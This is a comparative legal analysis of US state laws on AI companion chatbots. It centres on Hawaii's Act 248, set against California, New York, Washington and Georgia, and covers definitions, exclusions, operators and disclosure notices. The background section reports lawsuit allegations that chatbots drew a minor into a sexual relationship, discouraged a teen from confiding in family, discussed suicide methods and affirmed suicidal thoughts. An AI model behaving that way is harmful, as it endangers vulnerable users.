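# Hawaii's AI companion law (Act 248) compared with the companion chatbot laws of California, New York, Washington and Georgia

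## The laws and when each takes effect

Act 248 is Hawaii's law on companion chatbots, AI systems that keep up a continuing, human-like relationship with their users. Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 July 2026, and it took effect the same day. New York and California already had such laws in force, and Washington's and Georgia's laws take effect in 2027. In autumn 2026, California and New York each added a second, stricter law for minors. A company that offers a companion chatbot in all five states therefore has seven laws to follow.

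### What a companion chatbot is

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of one of these bills, describes companion chatbots as generative AI tools that simulate human connection. (Generative AI is software that composes new text, speech or images in response to what a user types or says.) People usually leave a search engine or a shop's customer service chat once they have what they need. They keep returning to a companion chatbot, perhaps every evening and to the same named character, to talk about things like a quarrel at school or a divorce. The software stores what it learns about the user and brings it up in later conversations.

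Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* exempts a customer-service chatbot if it does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, or if its makers did not design it to elicit emotional attachment. Hawaii's definition instead depends on whether a chatbot remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about feelings and continues to talk about personal matters.

Companion chatbots include more than apps sold as friends. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. It also mentions ChatGPT, which people often use like a companion. When the governor signed Washington's law, Nickelsburg (2026) reported in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* that it applies to ChatGPT and Claude but not to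 customer-service chatbots on corporate websites.

### Why the states legislated

The deaths of two teenagers prompted much of this legislation. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Her complaint alleges that the company built a product that is addictive to children, that one character drew her son into a romantic and sexual relationship, and that the service did not respond properly when he wrote about suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on those claims.

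The second California statute is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. He died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI denies that its product caused his death.

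These are allegations, and a death that follows long use of a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it. Lawmakers acted before the courts had settled the question. Lisa Wellman, sponsor of the Washington Senate's version of the bill, said she was alarmed by lawsuits and news reports about people who died by suicide after extended chatbot use. OPB's *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots* (2026) adds that some transcripts seem to show chatbots affirming users' suicidal thoughts. Gioino's *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" when she signed New York's second law.

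Legislators also considered how many young people use AI companions. The Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026) reports that 72% of teenagers have used AI companions and that nearly half report regular use. It cites "recent studies" without naming them, and the figures measure exposure rather than harm. The release also describes a US Senate hearing at which mothers testified about children who had died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. According to the findings in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), companion chatbots may offer accessible emotional support but also pose significant risks, especially to minors.

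States could sue chatbot companies even before these statutes. Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Levy's (2026) *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reported that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. But such a suit usually comes after the harm, and the state has to persuade a court that a general ban on deceptive or unfair conduct covers a chatbot's design. The new statutes specify in advance what an operator must do.

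### Four legal terms

- An operator is the person or company that a statute makes responsible for a companion chatbot. In Hawaii that is whoever develops the chatbot and makes it available to the public, while Washington's definition also reaches anyone who controls access to it.
- A knowledge standard fixes how sure an operator must be, or ought to have been, that a user is a minor (a person under 18) before the rules for minors apply.
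- A private right of action allows individuals, and not only the state, to sue over a breach. California's first law has one and Hawaii's does not.
- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, as Levy notes, but a warning does not displace a statute.

### Seven statutes in eighteen months

New York's legislators put rules for companion chatbots into the state budget, which they passed on the night of 8 May 2025 (WSKG, 2025). The rules became Article 47 of the state's General Business Law and took effect on 5 November 2025. *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (Bacal, 2025) describes New York as the first state to require certain safety guardrails for AI companions. Governor Hochul then reminded AI companies in an open letter that the law now applied to them, as WSHU reported in *Hochul reminds tech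 companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

California came next with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. JD Supra describes its requirements as fairly similar to New York's, with some differences in notices and protections for minors.

Three more states followed in 2026. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, had asked for a chatbot bill, and he signed HB 2225 on 24 March after votes of 74 to 21 in the House and 43 to 5 in the Senate. Georgia's SB 540 received only one vote against it across three roll calls. The bill history in PolicyRisk's *Online Internet Safety; certain disclosures related to conversational AI services; require* and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) both list the governor's signature on 11 May, four days before the Georgia Senate's announcement. Party seems to have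 mattered little to the subject, since all of SB 540's sponsors were Republicans and all of SB 243's were Democrats. Both chambers in Hawaii passed Act 248 on 6 May, about two months before Green signed it.

The two earliest states, California and New York, then each added a second law. Newsom signed Adam's Law (SB 1119), which introduces risk assessments and independent audits for children's safety, on 10 September 2026. Hochul signed Article 48, which bans a list of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors, on 28 October. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), the bill that created Article 48, leaves Article 47 in force unchanged, so an operator in New York must satisfy both. Adam's Law instead replaces SB 243's duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors with new ones.

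The digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the start date for the replacement duties but no date for deleting SB 243's duties towards known minors. A California statute ordinarily takes effect on the 1 January after its enactment, so unless the act postpones the deletion, the existing duties would lapse six months before their replacements begin.

The table lists the start dates in order. On 6 December 2026 three of the seven statutes bind an operator.

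| Start date | What begins | State | Signed | On 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Article 47 | New York | May 2025 | Binding |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 | California | 13 October 2025 | Binding |
| 14 July 2026 | Act 248 | Hawaii | 14 July 2026 | Binding |
| 1 January 2027 | HB 2225 | Washington | 24 March 2026 | Not yet |
| 1 January 2027 | Article 48 | New York | 28 October 2026 | Not yet |
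| 1 July 2027 | SB 540 | Georgia | 11 May 2026 | Not yet |
| 1 July 2027 | Most duties under Adam's Law | California | 10 September 2026 | Not yet |
| 1 July 2027 | Annual reports under SB 243 | California | (part of SB 243) | Not yet |
| 1 January 2028 | Annual reports under Act 248 | Hawaii | (part of Act 248) | Not yet |

Georgia gave operators almost fourteen months to prepare, and Washington gave them a little over nine months. Article 48 gives them about nine weeks, and Hawaii gave them no time to prepare.

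Hawaii's annual report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the preceding calendar year. A report filed in 2028 therefore covers 2027, so an operator must count these referrals from 1 January 2027. California's reports, which go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, start half a year earlier than Hawaii's, according to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 1119.

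Twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The seven not compared in this report are Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Rhode Island, and their laws all take effect in 2027.

### Act 248 in outline

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), or Act 248, requires an operator to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows or is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, it must always give the notice, either as a permanent label on the screen or at the start of each session and then hourly. For users of all ages, the operator must have a protocol for responding to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including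 reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service, and must measure suicide risk by evidence-based methods. It may not present the chatbot as a provider of professional mental health care, and it must take reasonable measures to prevent outputs that encourage a user to seriously injure someone else. The act also protects minors from sexual content, rewards at unpredictable intervals and attempts to keep them in a conversation, and it requires tools for minors and their parents to manage screen time. A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive act or practice under state consumer protection law, but individuals cannot sue under the act. The developer of an underlying AI model is not liable when another company builds a companion chatbot on it and breaks the rules.

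The act opens with the legislature's reasons for passing it. Legislators were concerned about systems that simulate emotion or encourage dependency in ways that may confuse or harm minors, and about design features that aim to prolong use. They also worried that minors were relying on chatbots for mental health guidance or in a crisis, when the systems were not fit for that purpose, and that some might mistake a chatbot for a human or a sentient being. Their other concerns were sexualised content, grooming and encouragement of self-harm. The legislature wrote that reporting, research and investigations have "raised significant concerns", which is a weaker claim than that companion chatbots have been shown to cause these harms. The findings cite no particular study or death.

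The Office of the Governor of Hawaii said in *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* (2026) that relying on generative AI for emotional and psychological support "is dangerous", especially for children. In the same release, Tia L. Roberts Hartsock, director of the state's Office of Wellness and Resilience, said that young people with trauma, for instance from abuse or neglect, probably turn to AI companions for connection more readily than most. She thought they might also be the least able to notice when such contact becomes unhealthy.

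The only case the Hawaii State Legislature cites is about social media. By its account, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable in March 2026 for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and for endangering children, and ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties. Legislators took the trial evidence to show that Meta deliberately makes its platforms addictive for young people. The case is weak evidence about chatbots, since a feed of other people's posts is a different product from a simulated friend. It is a better precedent for Hawaii's legal approach, because New Mexico won its penalties under consumer protection law and Hawaii placed its chatbot rules within its own consumer protection law.

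Washington's legislators started from the opposite premise, that companion chatbots differ from social media and video games because they can imitate empathy, affection and intimacy. The rules for minors reflect this difference. Hawaii bans giving minors points and similar rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique common in games and social apps. Washington's list omits that technique but covers chatbots that simulate loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave.

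## Deciding whether a chatbot is covered

An operator owes duties under a statute only if its product meets that statute's definition. The seven statutes contain four definitions. Hawaii, Georgia and New York's Article 47 share one, California's two laws share another, and Washington's HB 2225 and New York's Article 48 each have their own. A product can therefore be a companion chatbot under Washington's law but not under Hawaii's.

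### The three-part relationship test

The shared definition began in New York. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), which opens Article 47, an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" with a user by:

- retaining information on earlier interactions or sessions and on the user's preferences, so as to personalise the interaction and encourage further engagement;
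- asking questions about feelings that are unprompted and do more than answer what the user has said; and
- keeping up a continuing conversation about the user's personal life.

Georgia and Hawaii copied this almost word for word. Georgia and New York add that the relationship may be intimate, romantic or platonic. Hawaii leaves that sentence out, which probably changes nothing, since friendship is ordinarily understood as a human relationship.

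Because "and" joins the three items, a system must do all of them to be covered. A romance chatbot that remembers nothing from earlier sessions probably falls outside Hawaii's law, however intimate the conversation becomes. A state could argue that earlier messages in the same session are "prior interactions", but that stretches the phrase. An operator can therefore take a product out of the definition by removing one of the three features. Unprompted questions are probably the easiest to give up. The chatbot would still remember the user's troubles and discuss them at length, but would wait for the user to raise them.

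The word "designed" causes more difficulty. A company that sells a general assistant will argue that it built a tool for answering questions, and that any friendship is the user's doing. None of the three statutes specifies what evidence would settle this. A regulator might rely on marketing, internal documents or how the product behaves. Google has already put the company's side to Hawaii's legislators, in a hearing file that opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Google said that its safeguards for users under 18 help to prevent its Gemini assistant from simulating human-like relationships. If those safeguards work, they are good evidence that the version for minors is not a companion, but they don't show whether the version for adults is one, and Act 248's crisis protocol requirement covers adults too.

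"Unprompted" is hard to apply too. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write her father's death notice, and it drafts the notice and then asks how she is coping. The question goes beyond a direct response to her request, but she had brought up the death, so she arguably prompted it. One such question hardly proves that the assistant was designed to simulate a relationship, though a pattern of them across many users and sessions would be much stronger evidence.

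### Definitions based on capability

California's law covers any AI system with a natural language interface (one that people use by typing or speaking normally) that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", whatever its maker intended. The ways of meeting those needs include having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship. A system can be covered even if it never asks unprompted questions.

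The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, an analysis from a privacy think tank, calls California's definition "slightly broader" and describes it as focused on foreseeable use in emotional contexts. "Slightly" seems too mild, because California requires only capability, and a good general assistant can keep a lonely person company even if nobody built it for that. Adam's Law adopts the definition by cross-reference, so it covers the same products as SB 243.

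The Washington State Legislature used much of California's wording but left out the reference to social needs. HB 2225 covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, including by showing human-like features, and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It does not define "relationship". Washington's law covers roughly what California's does if the word means an emotional bond, but it covers any human-like chatbot that remembers earlier conversations if the word means only continuity.

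Both readings have support. The legislature's findings are about empathy, affection and intimacy, which suggests a bond. But the statute exempts customer-service bots only on certain conditions, one of which concerns sustaining a relationship. That condition would be odd if service bots could never have one. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), a comment from a free-market think tank while the bill was pending, warned that vague definitions would make compliance "a guessing game" and called for objective requirements based on concrete product features. New York's three-part test is better drafted by that standard, although it is also easier to design around.

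Article 48 has the broadest definition of all. The New York State Senate defined a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Levy described the article as a law about companion chatbots, but the definition doesn't mention emotion, memory or human-like manner, and it gives true AI companions only as one example. It covers almost anything people would call a chatbot, though a tool that returns a single answer and stops might be excluded because its responses are not "ongoing". The article's effect is narrower than its definition suggests, because it restricts only a list of features, and only where the user is a minor or the operator has not properly established that the user is an adult.

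### Exclusions

Most of the statutes then exclude some products by name. Act 248 excludes none, SB 540 has seven exclusions, HB 2225 has four, and Article 47 and SB 243 have three each. Article 48 has three exceptions, which lift its ban without changing its definition. The table groups these exclusions and exceptions by type of product, and a dash means the statute has none for that type.

| Product | Act 248 | SB 540 | Article 47 | SB 243 | HB 2225 | Article 48 |
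|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | – | If it sustains no relationship or is not built to elicit attachment | Yes | Yes | If it meets a test of relationship and emotion | If unable to leave its topic |
| Internal business use | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same test | Yes |
| Research, technical or productivity tool | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same test | If unable to leave its topic |
| Smart speaker | – | If built for neither relationship nor attachment | – | If it neither sustains a relationship nor is likely to stir emotion | As in SB 243 | – |
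| Video game character | – | If confined to the game | – | If confined to the game | If confined to the game | – |
| Film, television or theme park character | – | If confined to its subject | – | – | – | – |
| Curriculum-based teaching tool | – | If it offers no open-ended companionship | – | – | If it offers no open-ended companionship | – |

Washington's exclusion for business bots is ambiguous. It applies if the bot "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to elicit emotional responses. That could mean that the bot may do one but not both, or that it may do neither. A service bot that remembers each customer but stays strictly businesslike would be excluded under the first reading but not the second. The smart-speaker exclusion a few lines later uses "or" in the same place, which suggests that "and" was deliberate and that a bot loses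 the business exclusion only if it does both.

Several exclusions depend on whether the product can discuss topics outside its purpose. SB 243 and HB 2225 exclude a game bot only if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and cannot keep up a dialogue unrelated to the game. Georgia's game exclusions are similar. Article 48 applies this idea to ordinary business software, exempting a customer-service bot or a research tool from the ban only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

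That condition is hard to meet for a chatbot built on a large language model, which can produce text on nearly any subject. The operator has to block other subjects with instructions and filters, and users sometimes get round them. If a persistent teenager can get an airline's bot to discuss her break-up, the bot is able to respond on other subjects and doesn't meet the condition. It is also unclear whether a refusal counts as a response on a blocked subject, though a court would surely hesitate to penalize an operator because its bot declined to chat.

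New York's Article 48 uses Article 47's definition of an AI companion but not the paragraph containing its exclusions. A bot that Article 47 exempts as customer service is therefore exempt from Article 48 only if it also meets Article 48's stricter condition.

### Whether Hawaii's lack of exclusions matters

Exclusions matter little for most products, because the three-part test already leaves them out. Georgia applies the same test and then excludes seven categories. Its smart-speaker exclusion covers only devices not designed to sustain a relationship, which would fail the test anyway. A game character that can discuss only the game can hardly sustain a dialogue about the player's own life. The same is true of a teaching tool that sticks to the curriculum, although a tutor that regularly asks a pupil how she feels about her exams comes closer to meeting the test. Workplace bots fall outside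 Hawaii's law for a different reason, which is that an operator must make the companion available "to the public".

The laws differ more for friendly business software and general assistants. Suppose an airline's loyalty agent remembers a frequent flyer, asks how his mother's operation went and chats about the family he is flying to see. In Georgia, the airline could concede that the agent meets all three parts of the test and still argue that it did not design the agent to elicit emotional attachment. In New York, the maker of a general assistant could argue that it primarily designs and markets the product for efficiency or research, which Article 47 excludes. Neither company has a similar fallback argument in Hawaii, so each would have to show that its product does not meet the definition.

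### How Hawaii arrived at its definition

For most of its passage, the Hawaii bill applied to chatbots in general rather than companions in particular. As introduced on 23 January 2026, it regulated any "conversational artificial intelligence service", which the second Senate draft defined as publicly accessible software that primarily simulates human conversation. That definition covers almost every chatbot, so the draft had six exclusions: products for developers or researchers, features inside other software, tools for a narrow topic, products for commercial use by businesses, voice assistants and internal business systems.

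The exclusion for features inside other software was broad. Its plain wording would have excluded a companion built into a social media app, as long as the app was not itself a conversational service.

The second House draft removed every exclusion and kept the broad definition. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, told legislators that his side had secured definitions that "don't exempt Big Tech companies from accountability". William Caron, who testified as an individual, welcomed the change, saying it closed a loophole.

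Industry wanted the exclusions restored. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, objected that the definition was "overly broad" and would cover customer-service bots, productivity tools, wellness apps, AI tutors and language apps. It asked for seven exclusions that it attributed to the first House draft, including one for customer service. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, made the same request, and the broadband provider Charter proposed a shorter list. Google supported the bill but also wanted the exclusions restored. The objection to breadth was sound, because the bill at that stage would have required an operator to have a suicide protocol for a bot that explains phone bills.

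Restoring the exclusions would not have satisfied everyone. NetChoice (2026), another technology trade association, had already opposed the bill on 18 March, before the second House draft removed the exclusions. It objected to vague standards, data privacy mandates and the burden on smaller companies.

The third House draft kept the broad definition and still had no exclusions. The definition changed in the conference committee, where members of both chambers settle a final text. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep* (2026), dated 29 April, records that the committee replaced "conversational artificial intelligence service" with "AI companion" throughout and inserted the new definition. The report gives no reason. The new definition met the main industry objection without adopting the industry's list of exclusions. The law therefore still covered a companion that was a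 feature of a larger app, whereas CCIA's list could have exempted it. The change also brought Hawaii into line with New York. Senate committees had asked for parity with other states' laws early in the session, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388*.

The act's statement of purpose still refers to "conversational and companion-style" systems, wording left over from the wider bill. A state lawyer might cite that phrase in a borderline case, but it cannot easily override a definition that the same legislature deliberately narrowed.

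### Who counts as the operator

In Hawaii, the person responsible for an AI companion is whoever "develops and makes available" the product to the public. Every draft from the second Senate draft until the conference had "develops or makes available". The conference report lists 17 groups of amendments but does not mention this one, unless it is among the "technical, nonsubstantive" changes.

Hawaii's law defines an operator as one who develops a companion chatbot and makes it available to the public, and the use of "and" instead of "or" may make a substantive difference. Suppose one company builds a finished companion and licenses it to another, which sells it to the public under its own brand. The seller makes the companion available but did not develop it, while the builder developed it but does not deal with the public. On a literal reading, neither company is an operator, a problem that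 "or" would have avoided. A court could still find an operator by treating the seller's customisation as development, or by holding that the builder makes the product available through the seller.

The other states leave less room for this argument. Georgia's operator "owns, controls, or develops and makes available" the chatbot to users in the state. The most natural reading is that an operator must make the chatbot available and must also own, control or develop it. The seller in the example controls the product and offers it, so Georgia's law applies to the seller. California's law covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill* advises that this includes any entity deploying a chatbot that someone else developed. Adam's Law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only in educational settings and employers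 that offer one only to their workers.

Washington defines an operator as anyone who makes a chatbot available or "controls access to" it. An earlier version also included anyone who develops one, but the final definition does not. New York's Article 47 applies to anyone who operates or provides a companion, and to their affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. Article 48 has a similar list. It also defines "responsible party" to include any individual who effectively controls an operator's compliance, but never uses the term.

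Hawaii and Georgia also protect companies further back in the supply chain. Act 248 protects model developers only when a third party builds the companion, so a company that sells access to its model has no such protection for a companion it builds itself. The protection limits liability only under the section that creates it, so it is no defence to a claim under other law.

Georgia protects the developer of a "conversational AI service" that a separate operator offers to the public. The act does not define that phrase, but a service is more than a model, so the clause seems to protect developers of finished products as well as developers of models. Both states exempt app stores and search engines that only provide access, and Georgia also exempts hosting providers. Washington has no such clause, so a model supplier that can cut off a customer's access, or an app store that can remove an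 app, might have to argue that this power is not "controlling access" to a chatbot.

### Users and territory

Of the five states, only Hawaii defines a user as someone who "has or generates an account or profile" to use an AI companion. The definition of an AI companion also refers to a relationship with a user, so a service that works entirely without accounts or profiles may fall outside the act. Few companions work this way, because they usually need somewhere to store what they remember. A more common problem arises when a child talks to a companion through a parent's account. The parent has the account, so on a strict reading the child is not a user and is not covered by Act 248's protections for minors, which apply to users. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, but the text permits the argument.

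Georgia and Washington define a user as someone who interacts with the chatbot for personal use, and Article 47 has a similar test. Article 48 does not require personal use, and SB 243 does not define "user".

California, Georgia and Washington apply their laws to operators serving users in the state, and New York's Article 47 covers use within New York. None of the statutes depends on where the operator has its offices. Article 48, the most exact, applies to conduct occurring wholly or partly in New York and treats conduct as wholly outside the state when the user is physically elsewhere. It therefore protects a teenager from Ohio who is visiting Manhattan, but not a New Yorker on holiday in Florida.

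Act 248 does not expressly limit its coverage to people in Hawaii. The conference committee described the bill as covering services "in the State", but the operative text refers only to "the public". A court would probably still limit the Act to people in Hawaii, because the legislature wrote that it was protecting "the State's consumers".

### Six products compared

The table applies the definitions and exclusions to six invented products. The romance app remembers its users, asks about their feelings and requires an account. The general assistant remembers past conversations and helps with any task. The airline bot handles bookings, the game character talks only about its game, and the school tutor follows a curriculum and tracks each pupil's progress. The start-up's companion behaves like the romance app but runs on another company's model.

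| Product | Act 248 | SB 540 | Article 47 | SB 243 and Adam's Law | HB 2225 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General assistant with memory | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Airline service bot | No | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes, unless unable to leave its topic |
| Video game character | Probably not | No | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
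| School tutor | Probably not | No | Probably not | Unclear | No | Probably |
| Start-up's companion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The general assistant is the most important case because so many people use one. It remembers earlier conversations, and its users bring up personal matters, so the answer under the three-part test depends on how often it asks about feelings unprompted and whether its maker designed it to simulate a relationship. Both can change from one version to the next, so an update that makes the assistant warmer could bring it under Hawaii's law. In California and Washington, its ability to keep up a relationship is probably enough for it to be covered. Nickelsburg's report that HB 2225 applies to ChatGPT and Claude is consistent with this reading.

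The airline bot falls outside nearly all of these laws as long as it sticks to routine customer service. IAPP warns that a company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty "may easily stray" into Washington's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar doubt about California, where repeated dealings with a customer might begin to look like a relationship. But California excludes any bot used only for customer service, with no further conditions, so the airline has the better argument there.

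The result for the game character is different in New York because Article 48 has no exception for games. A character who portrays a human being would fall under one of the article's bans whenever the player is a minor. If the character could talk about anything, California's and Washington's exclusions would no longer apply, and it would probably be a companion chatbot in both states.

The tutor's position in California is uncertain because neither of the state's laws excludes school software. Its operator would have to show that a tool for teaching algebra cannot meet a pupil's social needs, which is easy if the tutor is terse but harder if it has a name and a cheerful manner. An earlier version of Washington's HB 2225 excluded educational entities from the definition of an operator, but the final law excludes only narrow, curriculum-based tools. In New York, the tutor would qualify for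 Article 48's exception only if it counted as "research or technical assistance", and it is not clear that teaching a child is either.

Hawaii's "develops" probably covers the start-up even though another company trained the model, because the developer shield describes the third party's product as a system "developed by" that third party. The start-up wrote the character, added the memory and decided when the chatbot asks about someone's day, and these choices make the product a companion.

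## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Operators of covered products must tell at least some users that they are not talking to a person. In Hawaii and California, adults must receive this notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. New York, Washington and Georgia require it for every user, at the start and then at least every three hours. All these laws except New York's Article 47 have stricter notice rules for minors.

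### When an adult must get a notice

Act 248 and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, both apply the test to a hypothetical reasonable person, not the actual user. Suppose a widower signs up for an app advertised as an AI girlfriend and after some months comes to believe that a real woman is writing to him. The operator probably owes him no notice, because a reasonable person would have understood the advertisement, even though he needs a notice more than most users do. A state could argue that the conversation matters more than the advertisement. If the character complains about her night shifts at a hospital in Ohio and sends photographs of herself, the conversation alone might mislead a reasonable person. Neither statute specifies how much weight to give to labels outside the chat, but an operator can avoid the dispute by showing every user a notice.

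Hawaii and California also don't specify when or how often an adult should see the notice. One notice at sign-up might be enough, but it would be hard to defend if the misleading conversation took place a year later.

New York requires a notice even if no user would mistake the chatbot for a human. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the relevant section of Article 47, requires the operator to give the notice at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice "need not exceed once per day", so someone who opens the app ten times in a day needs to see it only once. The daily limit can hardly apply to the three-hour reminders, because a long session would then never need a second notice and the three-hour rule would be pointless.

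Washington and Georgia use the same intervals without the daily limit. Georgia requires the opening notice at the start of "each interaction or session". The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), the final text of HB 2225, requires it at "the beginning of the interaction". An earlier version, *SHB 2225*, also required a notice whenever the user began a new session, but the legislature dropped that line. Each return is probably a new interaction, which would make the deleted line redundant, but an operator might cite the deletion to argue that a returning user needs no new notice.

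### The wording of the notice

None of the five laws prescribes exact wording for the notice. Hawaii's notice for adults must indicate that the companion is artificial intelligence and not human, and the California and Washington notices must convey much the same. New York's notice need only state, in speech or writing, that the user is not communicating with a human.

An earlier New York State Senate bill was much stricter. It required a fixed text in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, which ended by stating that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026) attributes that phrase to the law now in force, but the enacted section doesn't contain it. The phrase would have made a difference, because a user can know that a companion is software and still believe that it loves her.

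Of the five states, only California requires operators to warn users, wherever they access the service, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The warning must go to users of all ages, so a parent who opens the app should see it too. But the act doesn't require the operator to explain which minors are at risk or why. It also doesn't require the warning to be "clear and conspicuous", a standard it sets for the notice that the chatbot is not human.

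### Notices for minors

For a known minor, Hawaii requires the operator to show either a persistent visible disclaimer or a notice at the start of each session followed by hourly reminders. Each reminder must suggest a break and state that the conversation is not with a human.

The persistent disclaimer is the easier option for most operators because they don't have to time sessions or suggest breaks. It must be visible, however, so an operator whose companion works only by voice would have to use the other option.

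California requires operators to tell users they know are minors that they are interacting with artificial intelligence, but does not specify when. At least every three hours, operators must also remind these users that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law requires this reminder "by default", which suggests that users may be able to switch it off. Adam's Law will replace these duties.

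Washington and Georgia shorten the interval between notices from three hours to one for known minors and for chatbots directed at minors. The operator of a children's companion must therefore give hourly notices even if it doesn't know a particular user's age. Neither state requires a break reminder. New York's Article 47 applies one rule to users of all ages.

### A session of 4 hours and 10 minutes

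Suppose someone opens an AI companion for the first time on a Saturday and talks to it for 4 hours and 10 minutes without stopping. The table gives the minimum number of notices each law would require, as if Washington's and Georgia's laws were already in force.

| Law | Adult | Known minor |
|---|---|---|
| Act 248 | 1 if a reasonable person would think the companion human, otherwise 0 | A persistent disclaimer, or 5 notices (at the start and after 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours) |
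| SB 243 | 1 if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human, otherwise 0 | 2 (an AI disclosure, and a break reminder after 3 hours) |
| Article 47 | 2 (at the start and after 3 hours) | 2 (at the start and after 3 hours) |
| HB 2225 | 2 (at the start and after 3 hours) | 5 (at the start and after 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours) |
| SB 540 | 2 (at the start and after 3 hours) | 5 (at the start and after 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours) |

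Two of these counts could be lower. In New York, a user who had already seen the opening notice that day would need only the three-hour notice. In California, an operator might argue that it told the minor at sign-up that they would be talking to an AI, which would leave only the break reminder. The table omits California's suitability warning because it isn't tied to a session.

The counts can also change if the user takes a break. Bacal points out that New York's law does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins, and the other four laws don't either. Suppose the user stops for dinner after two and a half hours, then talks for another hour and forty minutes. If dinner ends the interaction, an adult in New York gets one notice instead of two, because neither part lasts three hours and the opening notice is required only once a day. An adult in Georgia still gets two, one at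 the start of each part. A minor under Hawaii's hourly option still gets five, three before dinner and two after.

### Claims to be human

Washington has the broadest rule against chatbots contradicting the notice that they are not human, according to Tobey and colleagues. An operator must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, whether or not the user asks, and from generating anything else that conflicts with the notice.

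HB 2225 has no exception for role-play. If a user asks for a detective story and the chatbot, in character, describes growing up in Chicago, it has arguably claimed to be human. But the operator only has to take reasonable measures, and it could argue that it does so by keeping the notice in place and having the chatbot break character when a user sincerely asks whether it is human.

Georgia's rule protects only users whom the operator knows, or reasonably should have known, to be minors. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from making statements to these users that would lead a reasonable person to think it is human, including explicit claims that it is sentient and denials of the notice. Unlike Georgia's hourly notice, this rule does not automatically apply to every chatbot marketed to children.

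Hawaii's rule covers users of all ages, but only when they are seeking or receiving crisis intervention services for suicide or self-harm. The operator must then take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from passing as human. The law defines crisis intervention to include any communication intended to give immediate support to a user who mentions suicide, so the rule probably applies as soon as the companion responds to a mention of suicide, even if the user has not contacted a hotline.

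Outside a crisis, Act 248 does not expressly forbid a companion to claim that it is human. The claim may require the operator to give an adult user a notice, but the companion could then tell the user to ignore the notice. A state might argue that a notice is not "clear" if the companion contradicts it, or that the claim is deceptive under general consumer law. SB 243 and Article 47 have the same gap, though Article 48 will restrict portrayals of human beings when the user is a minor.

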